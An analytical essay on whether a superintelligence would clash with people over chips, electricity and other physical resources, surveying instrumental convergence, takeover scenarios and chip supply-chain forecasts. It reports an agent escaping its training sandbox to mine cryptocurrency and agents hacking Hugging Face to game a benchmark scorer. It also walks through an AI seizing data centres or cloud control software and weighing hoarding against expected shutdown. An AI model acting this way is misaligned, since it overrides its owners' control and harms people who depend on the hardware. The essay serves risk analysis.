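# Would a superintelligence clash with humans over ore, power grids and computing infrastructure?

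## What the dispute is about

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs, that far outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. None is known to exist. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists, philosophers and bloggers have argued about whether such a system would compete with people for physical resources such as chips, electricity, metal, land and sunlight. Most writers on both sides imagine an AI that is indifferent rather than malicious, meaning that it gives human welfare no weight. They disagree about what such an AI would do.

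One camp holds that an AI indifferent to people would take whatever serves its goal. Farms, power stations and human bodies all consist of matter and energy in convenient places, and almost any project could use some of it. Because the AI would give no weight to harming people, even a small gain would be enough reason to take these resources.

The other camp holds that a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with what people use. Human bodies need a narrow range of things, such as fresh water, mild air and topsoil, that are of little use to a machine. Most of what a machine could use lies where nobody lives. Taking things from people would lead to conflict, which takes effort even when the stronger side is sure to win. On this view, a superintelligence would treat people roughly as people treat insects, mostly ignoring them and occasionally stepping on one.

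### Why different goals lead to the same resources

The argument that a superintelligence would take resources goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who posted *The Basic AI Drives* on his website in 2007 and published it in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro (2008) assumes only a system that foresees the consequences of its actions and picks the actions most likely to meet its goals, regardless of how its software works inside.

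In a talk whose transcript he later put online as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot that plays chess. If someone switches the robot off, it can't play any more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that. A better algorithm would improve all its future games, so it also has a reason to rewrite itself. More computing power would help too, and so would money for chess books and tutors. The robot's reasons to seek survival and money follow from its goal and its ability to plan, although nobody wrote them into the goal. Omohundro argues more generally that space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost any goal, and that an agent without concern for others has no particular reason to mind whom it hurts in getting them.

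A later text on his site, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that an agent that gets resources sooner can use them for longer and gains a first-mover advantage in keeping others from using them. Keeping others out makes sense only for rival resources, such as electricity or copper, where one party's use leaves less for others. A chess opening is not rival, since any number of players can use it at once.

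In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a general form and its usual name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that many intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, because these aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that people file tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing makes sense for all sorts of plans.

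Bostrom thought that an AI would keep acquiring resources after it had enough, even with no rivals to impress. With mature technology, it could turn plain matter and energy into more computers, spare copies or stronger defences, and there is no obvious point at which these stop being useful. Acquiring resources would also become easier. One self-copying space probe could start an expansion that supplies its own resources, so even slight benefits would justify launching it. He applied this even to the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, the AI could use spare resources to check the count, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI continues if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

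The distinction between satiable and insatiable goals matters throughout the dispute. A limited amount of resources can fully meet a satiable goal, while more resources always serve an insatiable goal a little better. The goal of making 32 paperclips looks satiable, but the AI in the example behaves insatiably because using more resources has no downside for it and it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom adds that gathering more may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or that faces competitors of similar power.

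An AI's goal need not contradict ours for the two to clash. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube. But painting and cutting both take energy, and energy used for one can't be used for the other. If each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds. Even the possibility of a shortage gives each of them a motive to secure energy before it runs short.

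### A model with regions and robots

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into *n* regions. At each step the agent picks an action in every region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and the action there. The agent also owns a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter and technology. It shares the pool out among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. Some actions use resources up and some produce new ones. At the end the agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a score for each region,

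U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and it follows a plan with the highest total it can reach.

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is constant, which means a city, a forest and bare rock there would all add the same amount to the total. Let region *i* be the one where people live.

The key idea is a "cheap lunch", Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a course of action in one region that gives back at least what it used at every step, and something more at some step. Suppose the agent's plan for the other regions leaves three robots idle. If those three can enter the human region and build a fourth from what they find there, and all four remain available afterwards, the agent has had a cheap lunch. The paper's first lemma shows that if a plan gains the agent nothing from the human region, adding a cheap lunch that draws only on idle resources keeps the plan feasible and its score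 at least as high. This is because no work elsewhere loses an input, and the human region contributes the same constant to the score whatever happens to it.

The agent has no motive to disturb the human region if doing so would only score as well as leaving it alone, but it gains one when the fourth robot makes possible some action elsewhere that raises the total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful agents would have incentives to reshape the space that humans occupy unless their goals value the state of that space, and they warn that even then it may not be safe. They expect such agents to trade, but only while trade gains them more than force would. They say the mathematics will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing.

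The model supports a good reply to the objection that resources are plentiful elsewhere. Its agent acts in every region rather than choosing between them, and already having plenty is no reason for it to turn down more when taking it requires no sacrifice. Abundant metal in the asteroid belt therefore does not by itself protect a copper mine in Chile.

But the model lets people fight back only within their own region. If they destroyed the three robots, the raid would no longer be a cheap lunch and the lemma would not apply. The equations leave out retaliation against the agent's property in other regions, since each region responds only to what the agent does there. This is a large omission, because the second camp rests much of its case on the losses such retaliation would cause.

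Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October, make the condition explicit. Give an agent a larger set of possible plans, Π₂ instead of Π₁, where Π₂ contains everything in Π₁. Let the old plans keep their value and charge nothing for the change. Then the best expected value within reach cannot fall:

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁.

Extra resources give an AI more possible plans, but those plans may be useless, so its best plan may be no better than before. The guarantee that its best plan will be no worse holds only if acquiring the resources has no downside. In practice, acquisition takes time, changes the environment and can provoke a response. It may still be worthwhile, but the AI has to weigh these effects against the gains. For example, an AI that seizes a power station can run it, but can no longer buy electricity as a customer at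 peace with everyone.

### Would it be that kind of agent?

All the arguments so far depend on a system that looks for every route to its goal. Grace doubts that useful AI has to be like this. She accepts that a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one consistent measure, has reason to want control of potentially everything for many such measures. The exceptions are goals that are easy to satisfy and goals that concern only the near future. But real systems cannot maximise exactly, because that takes more computation than any machine can perform.

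Grace pictures something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, far toward the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. She thinks there is a lot of room on it for "weak pseudo-agents", systems that reliably push toward an outcome in familiar settings without looking for strange new ways to bring it about. One example she imagines is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It could be very good at tidying without having any rule that would lead it to seek copper.

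Omohundro answered this in his talk by arguing that inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. A system that can rewrite itself would notice the waste and correct its preferences, and repeated corrections would lead it toward becoming a consistent maximiser. Grace accepts that some such pressure exists, but she asks how strong it is and whether the corrections work. An agent with circular preferences among fruits can change how much it values oranges and end up with a different circle. She also sees commercial pressure in the other direction. If maximisers are dangerous to their owners, buyers have reason to want something tamer, much as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success by surprising means.

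How reassuring this is depends on which systems people build. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing something closer to the bundle of reflexes, but she was describing that year's systems, which she said were not the concern. Her argument is also little reassurance about the price of electricity. In one of her scenarios, some AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, more or less as a capable manager would, with no plan to seize anything. Such systems would still buy power, and enough of them would drive up its price.

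The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis by asking whether rationality would still bias an agent's choices if chance alone picked its desires. Gallow finds that it would. The biases include one toward choices that leave less to chance and another toward preserving the agent's existing desires, which Bostrom had predicted. A preference for leaving less to chance is harder to turn into a prediction about ore or power grids, because stockpiling resources guards against bad luck but fighting over them adds risk.

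A tendency across random desires is also not enough to predict the behavior of one machine whose makers tried to shape its goals. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem shows that optimal policies tend to keep options open in environments with certain symmetries and under certain assumptions about rewards. It doesn't establish whether a trained system follows anything like an optimal policy, which is an empirical question.

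I would be wrong, then, to treat instrumental convergence as a law of machine behaviour.

 It is a claim about consistent, far-sighted agents, and it is strongest where the goal is insatiable and acquisition is cheap.

### Too far above us to compete

In an online discussion of these arguments, Davey Morse says the danger depends on how intelligent the AI is. He thinks machines of roughly human intelligence might well compete with people, and he finds it hard to imagine an early superintelligence not wanting the electricity from existing plants. But he also thinks the two sides would be comparably powerful at that stage and could negotiate, and that the machines might value human senses and minds. He sees no reason to assume that incomparably more intelligent machines would run on the same resources as people, just as people who harvest solar power generally don't compete with ants. He adds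 that leaving things as they are takes much less energy than tearing them up, provided they are not the main obstacle.

The claim that a superintelligence would use different resources is the weaker part of this argument. Every known physical process uses matter and energy, and it is hard to say what a more intelligent machine would use instead. It might turn to geothermal heat or a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light), but people depend on sunlight too. New physics might supply an alternative, but nobody has identified one. Human history is not very reassuring either. Drilling for oil disturbs more than chopping wood does, and the refined tastes of rich societies depend on vast amounts of farming and mining.

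Morse's remark about effort is better, because it holds even if the machine could use what people have. But the order of events is a problem for his account. An AI that becomes incomparably superior has probably passed through the stage at which he expects competition, and it may already possess the power plants by the end of that stage. People could also be in danger without any contest over resources, just as a lion kills an antelope without being in conflict with it over anything.

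Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian software entrepreneur, reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 blog post by asking what makes two species fight over a resource. He argues that the resource must be both scarce and valuable enough to justify the fight, and he doubts that both conditions would often hold for a superintelligence. Polar cold is good for cooling, a vacuum for making electronics, and strong constant sunlight for solar panels, so the places that suit a machine best are ones where few people live. He adds that a superintelligence could easily tolerate a journey of centuries to another star because it does not age.

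Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that an AI with the goal of making paperclips always prefers one more, however many it can make elsewhere. It would therefore prefer to turn the Earth into paperclips if doing so didn't reduce the number it could make from other resources. In Svedic's terms, every usable resource is scarce to an agent with an insatiable goal, so his first condition always holds. Conflict then depends on whether the agent would gain more from the resource than it would lose by fighting for it.

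World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015) raises a more practical objection. The blogger thinks the scenario improbable but agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI needs a great deal of space and energy, which people now control and may not be willing to give up. Svedic's machine may be better off in the Arctic or in orbit, but it still has to get there from a building that belongs to someone.

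The second camp has stronger arguments about what an AI would lose by fighting. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that an artificial general intelligence whose goals diverge from ours would most likely cooperate with people or avoid them. Bargaining models of war give a related reason for restraint, since fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided. But the essay's argument concerns agents that are powerful relative to each other. It weakens as people lose the ability to harm the AI, which is the situation Morse finds reassuring.

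### How people could lose a resource

The word "clash" suggests violence, but violence is only one way people can end up without something they depend on. In a seizure, the AI takes a resource against its holders' will, by force, theft or sabotage. Omohundro's chess robot does this when it breaks into computers or robs a bank.

The AI, or a company that runs it, could legally outbid other buyers for electricity or land. The owners who sell may profit greatly while their neighbours go without. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. It does not rule out this outcome because, as Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), people's labour may be worth less than the land they live on.

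An AI can also harm people as a by-product, without wanting what they lose. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark asks the reader to imagine running a hydroelectric project and finding an anthill in an area about to be flooded. The valley floods even though the engineer does not hate ants and has no use for the anthill. Waste heat from machines could similarly damage a climate that people need but the machines do not.

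An argument against one of these often does not apply to the others. Svedic's point about the losses that fighting brings counts against seizure, but it has little bearing on a buyer whom the law protects, or on damage that nobody notices until it is far along.

### Three tests

Whether a superintelligence would clash with humans over a resource depends on the resource. Copper, sunlight and a stable climate differ in who needs them, where else they occur and how people would react to losing them. Three tests show these differences.

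The test of need is whether the AI would use the resource at all. Morse's argument falls under this test. A machine has no use for topsoil itself, though it may want the ground underneath. By-product harm complicates the test, because people can lose a resource that the AI has no use for. In that case, one has to examine the activity that does the damage.

The test of alternatives is whether taking the resource from people is the easiest way for the AI to get it. The rest of the Solar System holds far more matter and energy than people use, but an AI that starts on Earth would first have to build the means to reach it. Delay also matters, because a tonne of refined copper in a warehouse this year may be worth more to the AI than a thousand tonnes in an asteroid decades from now.

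The test of response is whether the AI would lose more from the human reaction than it would gain. People might cut off power, destroy equipment, stop supplying parts or pass a law. How much this matters depends on how much the AI still relies on people.

Let *g* be what the resource is worth to the AI, *c* what the AI would spend taking it from people, *r* the loss it expects from their response, and *e* what it would spend getting the same amount elsewhere. An AI with a satiable goal, which needs the amount only once, takes it from people if *c* + *r* is less than both *g* and *e*. For an AI with an insatiable goal, the comparison with *e* determines only which source it uses first. Even if it starts elsewhere, it later takes from people too, as long as *g* still exceeds *c* + *r*. Abundance elsewhere can therefore delay the taking without preventing it. The delay has some value, because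 *g* may fall as the AI's stock grows. But *r* may also fall, and faster, if the AI spends those years learning to do without human workers and human power stations.

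## Chips and data centres

An AI needs chips more clearly than it needs any other contested resource, because it stops working when its processors do. More chips would also let it run more copies of itself and train better successors. The open questions are how it would get them and how long they would stay useful if people stopped maintaining them.

### Who holds the stock

Most advanced AI runs on specialised processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The research group Epoch AI totals these chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia processor. In its *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and networking, so it is only a rough guide to useful work. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents.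 Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to operation.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Customs records show a similar concentration by country, with the United States receiving 72% of AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

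OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no AI hardware and rent it from cloud companies. An AI at OpenAI that wanted more hardware for itself would have to get past both OpenAI and its cloud provider, either of which could cut it off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, with wide margins of error. The total, about 6.1 million, was less than two-fifths of the AI hardware then running. Much of the rest ranks advertisements and videos, improves search results or serves other cloud customers.

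The largest data centres now use as much power as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin more than twice the size of New Carlisle for 2028. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

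Even so, no single data centre holds much of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching about 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026. That was less than 5% of the capacity running worldwide five months earlier, so anyone who seized the largest site by force would gain only a small share. An AI would gain much more by taking control of the software that one or two cloud companies use to manage their machines.

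### A shortage without a superintelligence

People already compete with AI for memory chips. Phones, laptops and cars need ordinary working memory, called DRAM, while AI processors need a fast, stacked version called high-bandwidth memory. The same few manufacturers make both. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, reports that making one bit of high-bandwidth memory takes the capacity needed to make roughly three bits of ordinary memory. Manufacturers serve AI buyers first because those buyers care less about price. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three big producers, said it would scale back part of its consumer business to keep supply for AI buyers.

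Memory prices have risen sharply since. The market researcher Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* attributes most of the revenue growth to higher prices. Dividing revenue by shipments gives an average price about four and a half times that of a year earlier, although part of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

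The memory shortage affects buyers of cheap devices most. According to The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs*, memory was set to account for 43% of the component cost of phones priced under about $200. The research firm Gartner forecast that in 2026 PC shipments would fall by 10.4% and PC prices would rise by 17%, while smartphone shipments would fall by 8.4% and smartphone prices would rise by 13%. Samsung's finance chief expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026).

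AI demand is only one cause of the memory chip shortage. In Dawn's *Memory chip crunch set to drive up smartphone prices* (2025), William Keating, who heads a semiconductor consultancy, points out that manufacturers had deliberately cut spending on new capacity for years to prevent another collapse in prices. Memory is now so profitable that they have a strong incentive to build, and Samsung has announced a new plant. Markets normally end shortages this way, and a superintelligence that bought its chips would prompt the same response. But a new plant takes years to build, and until then the highest bidder gets the chips.

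In the memory shortage, companies have outbid other buyers. Nobody has seized anything, and the sellers are happy, but a student who needs a cheap laptop has to pay more or go without. Humans run the companies buying the memory, so the shortage isn't evidence of what an AI would want. It does suggest that people can react mildly to losing a resource when the loss comes as a higher price. Gartner, for example, expects people to keep their old devices longer.

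### What current agents have done

Two recent incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using other software) are relevant to whether such systems seek computing resources.

ROME is an open-source agent for programming and similar work, developed by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes an incident during reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. The agent was practising tasks on Alibaba Cloud servers, in what the developers intended as a closed environment, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of forbidden traffic from those servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. The alerts recurred across separate training runs, so they compared the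 times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had reached outside its environment and diverted some of the GPUs to mining.

Nobody had asked the agent to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase recalls Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, but the published account doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour was an example of it. The agent may have mined currency to buy itself more computing power, which would be a good example, or it may have reproduced a familiar sequence of commands from its training data, which would not. The developers don't state how much computing power it diverted, and they quote none of its reasoning. They responded by writing tasks with hidden security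 traps, along with model solutions that avoid the traps, and adding these to the training.

The second incident took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. So the agents were after knowledge, which one party can use without leaving less for others, and the harm came from how they tried to get it.

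We can infer very little about a superintelligence from these cases. Both sets of agents were far less capable, and both were under pressure to earn a score, which shapes behaviour in ways that may not carry over to other systems. In neither case did an agent hold on to hardware against its owners' wishes or pursue a long plan to accumulate it. But ROME does show that an AI can put people's processors to unauthorised use without being brilliant or deeply at odds with them.

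### From quartz to a working rack

If a much more capable system took a data centre, the data centre would begin to lose value at once, because processors break and only a very long industrial chain can replace them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face case, described that chain in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

Chip production starts at specialised mines that supply quartz pure enough for semiconductor work. Factories turn silicon into thin discs called wafers. Lithography machines then use light to print circuit patterns onto the wafers, layer by layer, and the finished wafers are cut into dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. Chip fabrication is a severe bottleneck. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026).

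A die still needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to become a usable AI processor. The packaging joins the die and the memory on a common base with very dense wiring. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, measured by value. That leaves little spare supply for a newcomer. The packaged processors then go into servers, and the servers into buildings with power supplies, network cables, pumps and cooling equipment. All of this wears out too. Cotra compares maintaining it to the way a living body constantly repairs itself.

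People are involved at every one of these stages, though often not where an outsider would expect. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. People remain because somebody has to fix the machines that break down at night, and because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from producing a particular fault. Much of that knowledge is not in any textbook. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and manuals stayed, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

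Lee's examples of work outside the factory are mining, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and crawling under floors to connect them. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but somebody has to be there for the remaining 1%. If the supply chain needs ore from a mine in Chile, that person has to be in Chile. Running every lithography machine in Taiwan would not give an AI any more chips if it could not also mend a pump at the mine.

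### A seized cluster over five years

A simple calculation gives an idea of how fast a captured data centre would shrink. Let the cluster start with 100,000 processors, let a fraction *f* of the working ones fail for good each year, and let nobody replace them. After *t* years the number still working is

N(t) = 100,000 × (1 − f)ᵗ.

The failure rates below are assumptions that run from mild to harsh, not measurements.

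| Permanent failures per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98,000 | 94,100 | 90,400 |
| 5% | 95,000 | 85,700 | 77,400 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 72,900 | 59,000 |

On these figures, the AI loses between 10% and 40% of its processors in five years. Those losses would be a nuisance, but they would not disable a superintelligence within months.

The table understates losses in some respects. It treats each processor separately, but several usually share a server. If eight share one, and a single dead processor makes the whole server useless, the chance that the server still works after five years at a 5% annual failure rate is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A capable operator would limit this loss by running servers with dead processors in them or moving the working ones to other servers. Power and cooling failures are harder to work around, since one failed pump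 or transformer can stop thousands of healthy chips at once. The table also assumes a constant failure rate, which leaves out ageing and so understates losses in the later years.

An AI that seized chips would also see its share of the world's computing power shrink as people made more, even if none of its own chips broke. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If such growth continues for long enough, the total stock grows at about the same rate. At that rate, an AI that seized every AI chip in the world today, and got no new ones while people went on manufacturing them, would hold at most 40% of the world's AI computing power after one year, about 6% after three years and about 1% after five. Because sales have grown so fast, the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted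 for ever, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

Captured chips are therefore most valuable in the first year or two. Whoever takes them has to use them to build something more lasting before the rest of the world overtakes them. The obvious candidate is a chain of mines, factories and robots that works without people.

### When could machines run the chain alone?

Cotra calls the end point self-sufficient AI, meaning a set of AI systems, with all the machinery behind them, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. In Planned Obsolescence she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are the judgments of well-informed people rather than the output of a model,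 so the reasons behind them matter more than the numbers.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is wrong with today's robots. Cotra understands that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she suspects they are of little use mainly because their control software is poor. If so, better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can hold a fragile object with just enough force. A human body lasts for decades and heals when cut, whereas a prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days.

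*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that an AI can copy software in moments, but somebody or something has to build each robot. Cotra asks Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate once good robots existed and production was doubling every year. Suppose that factories make 10,000 good robots this year and double their output annually. They will have made more than a million by the end of the seventh year and about ten million by the end of the tenth, but they won't reach a hundred million until the fourteenth. Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of bodies, which factories could build within her ten years, but Lee has in mind a hundred million or a billion, which would take longer. These totals also count every robot ever made, so if each one breaks down within weeks, far fewer will be at work.

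Lee's caution comes from watching other machines that seemed nearly ready. Six years before the interview, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't name a missing breakthrough that would explain why. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, and the remaining 1% took most of a decade.

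Cotra suggests two ways AI systems could acquire the knowledge that exists only in workers' heads. Companies may train them on the tasks that require it because automating those tasks is profitable, or the systems may become general enough to learn an unfamiliar job from manuals and a few bad attempts. She expects strong pressure to automate chip production, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese factories can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but isn't convinced that human labour is what limits them. If it isn't, automation would do little more than save some salaries.

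Cotra also sees a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence in a data centre directs laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades. This disagreement is the hardest to resolve because trends in robot sales and chip output provide no evidence about it. A sudden success would also make the rest of the debate irrelevant.

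Cotra and Lee agree that well before an AI was fully self-sufficient, it could get by with people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as it tells them. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee first suggests tens of millions, then admits that he doesn't know whether the number is in the millions or the hundreds of millions. This matters for the question of conflict because even hundreds of millions would be a small part of humanity.

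### People as servants

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and writer, sees this dependence as a reason for calm. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, he imagines a mediocre AI planning how to use humanity. It would have people build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earths, a job too messy for robots, and connect AI to everything, while believing it was all their own idea. Stock points out that people are already doing this, at great expense and often late into the night. He sees no reason a superintelligence would want to get rid of such cheap and willing helpers.

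This is a fair description of the present. People still have to mend the pumps, and an AI that drove them away from its data centres now would be left with the shrinking cluster in the table. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because part of the work Stock describes people doing for AI would make those people unnecessary. In his own account of how an AI could get rid of humanity, the AI waits a hundred years while people mass-produce intelligent robots, train them to do everything people now do and hand over commerce and transport. Then it switches itself off, and everything that depends on it stops working. Stock doesn't believe this would happen, because he can't see what would motivate it. But once the robots are ready, the AI's need for people would no longer prevent it.

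Being useful to an AI also protects people less than it seems to, even while it lasts. An AI may need technicians but not everyone else, and it may not need those technicians to be free or comfortable. Cotra says that AI systems could take control of the world and keep it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Stock could reply that technicians depend on the rest of society for food and training, and that they might not work well for a power that had harmed their families. The strength of that reply depends on how many people the supply chain needs, and Lee cannot provide that number.

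### Applying the three tests

An AI needs processors, though better software reduces that need for a time. Cotra notes that AI systems could shrink themselves so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but she expects these savings to run out eventually.

The usual argument that resources are plentiful elsewhere does not apply to processors, because they cannot be mined from asteroids and people own practically every one on Earth. An AI would have to rent or buy them, make its own, or take them. It could not make them until it could run the semiconductor supply chain. Renting or buying is easy by comparison, and people have been eager to supply AI with hardware. As long as they remain willing, an AI would have little reason to steal it.

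The human response strengthens the case for buying, because the people who would be robbed also make the next generation of chips. Suppose that by peaceful means an AI can get a share *s* of the world's computing power, and that this total grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that a seizure would bring it the whole of today's stock but cut it off from all new chips, and that 5% of the stolen processors fail each year. After *t* years it has more computing power from peace than from theft if

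s > (0.95 ÷ 2.5)ᵗ = 0.38ᵗ.

The threshold share falls from 38% after one year to about 5.5% after three and 0.8% after five, so a patient AI would do better with a modest share acquired honestly later than with everything that exists today.

This calculation is weakest in how it defines the AI's share. OpenAI's systems run on well over a million H100-equivalents, but they use that capacity for OpenAI's work. An AI with other goals gets no benefit from processors that are busy answering people's questions. Its own *s* may be close to zero, which would make even a short-lived hoard attractive. ROME already had plenty of GPUs around it when it diverted some of them to a different use. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it or switch it off has even less to gain from waiting.

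The growth rate is also uncertain, since no industry can grow 2.5-fold a year for very long, and slower growth raises the threshold. The most important assumption is that a seizure would cut off the supply of new chips. This holds only while people run the mines and factories, and it becomes less true as the AI grows more independent, meaning that it could produce a larger share of its full output without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The assumption may stop holding in the 2030s on Cotra's forecast, but probably not until the second half of the century on Lee's.

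## Electricity and the power grid

Processors need electricity, and so do homes, hospitals and factories. A grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If customers use more than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls; if they use less, it rises. Generators disconnect automatically when the frequency strays too far, which can turn a small mismatch into a blackout. Electricity that one customer uses is therefore unavailable to others at that moment. A data centre and a town can share a power station for years without trouble but still compete for its output for an hour on a hot evening.

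A sudden drop in demand can be as hard for a grid to handle as a shortage. On the morning of 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia that had been drawing nearly 4,000 megawatts, about five times the average demand of San Diego, abruptly switched from the grid to their own backup generators. PJM (2026), which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., reports that its operators and those of the utility Dominion had to act quickly to control voltage and frequency. Sensors as far away as Chicago detected the disturbance, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*.

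Grid operators hold some generation in reserve for surprises, but reserves can run low even in mild weather. In October 2026, unusually warm days coincided with planned maintenance in the region served by the grid operator PJM, and PJM recalled power plants that were due to be out of service. The federal Department of Energy let it call on backup generators at large sites as a last resort, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The newsletter writer kilovar1959 notes in *The October Tell* that PJM never came close to rolling blackouts that week and never used the backup generators. But by then PJM had needed federal emergency orders for seven events in 2026.

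A power shortage can last for years even if everyone agrees that the grid needs more plants and somebody is willing to pay for them. Before a power plant or a large data centre can connect to PJM's grid, PJM has to study the effects, which takes two years. In November it asked federal regulators to let it shorten this to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. Construction adds more time, as does the wait for large transformers, which manufacturers build to order.

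### How long until data centres used everything?

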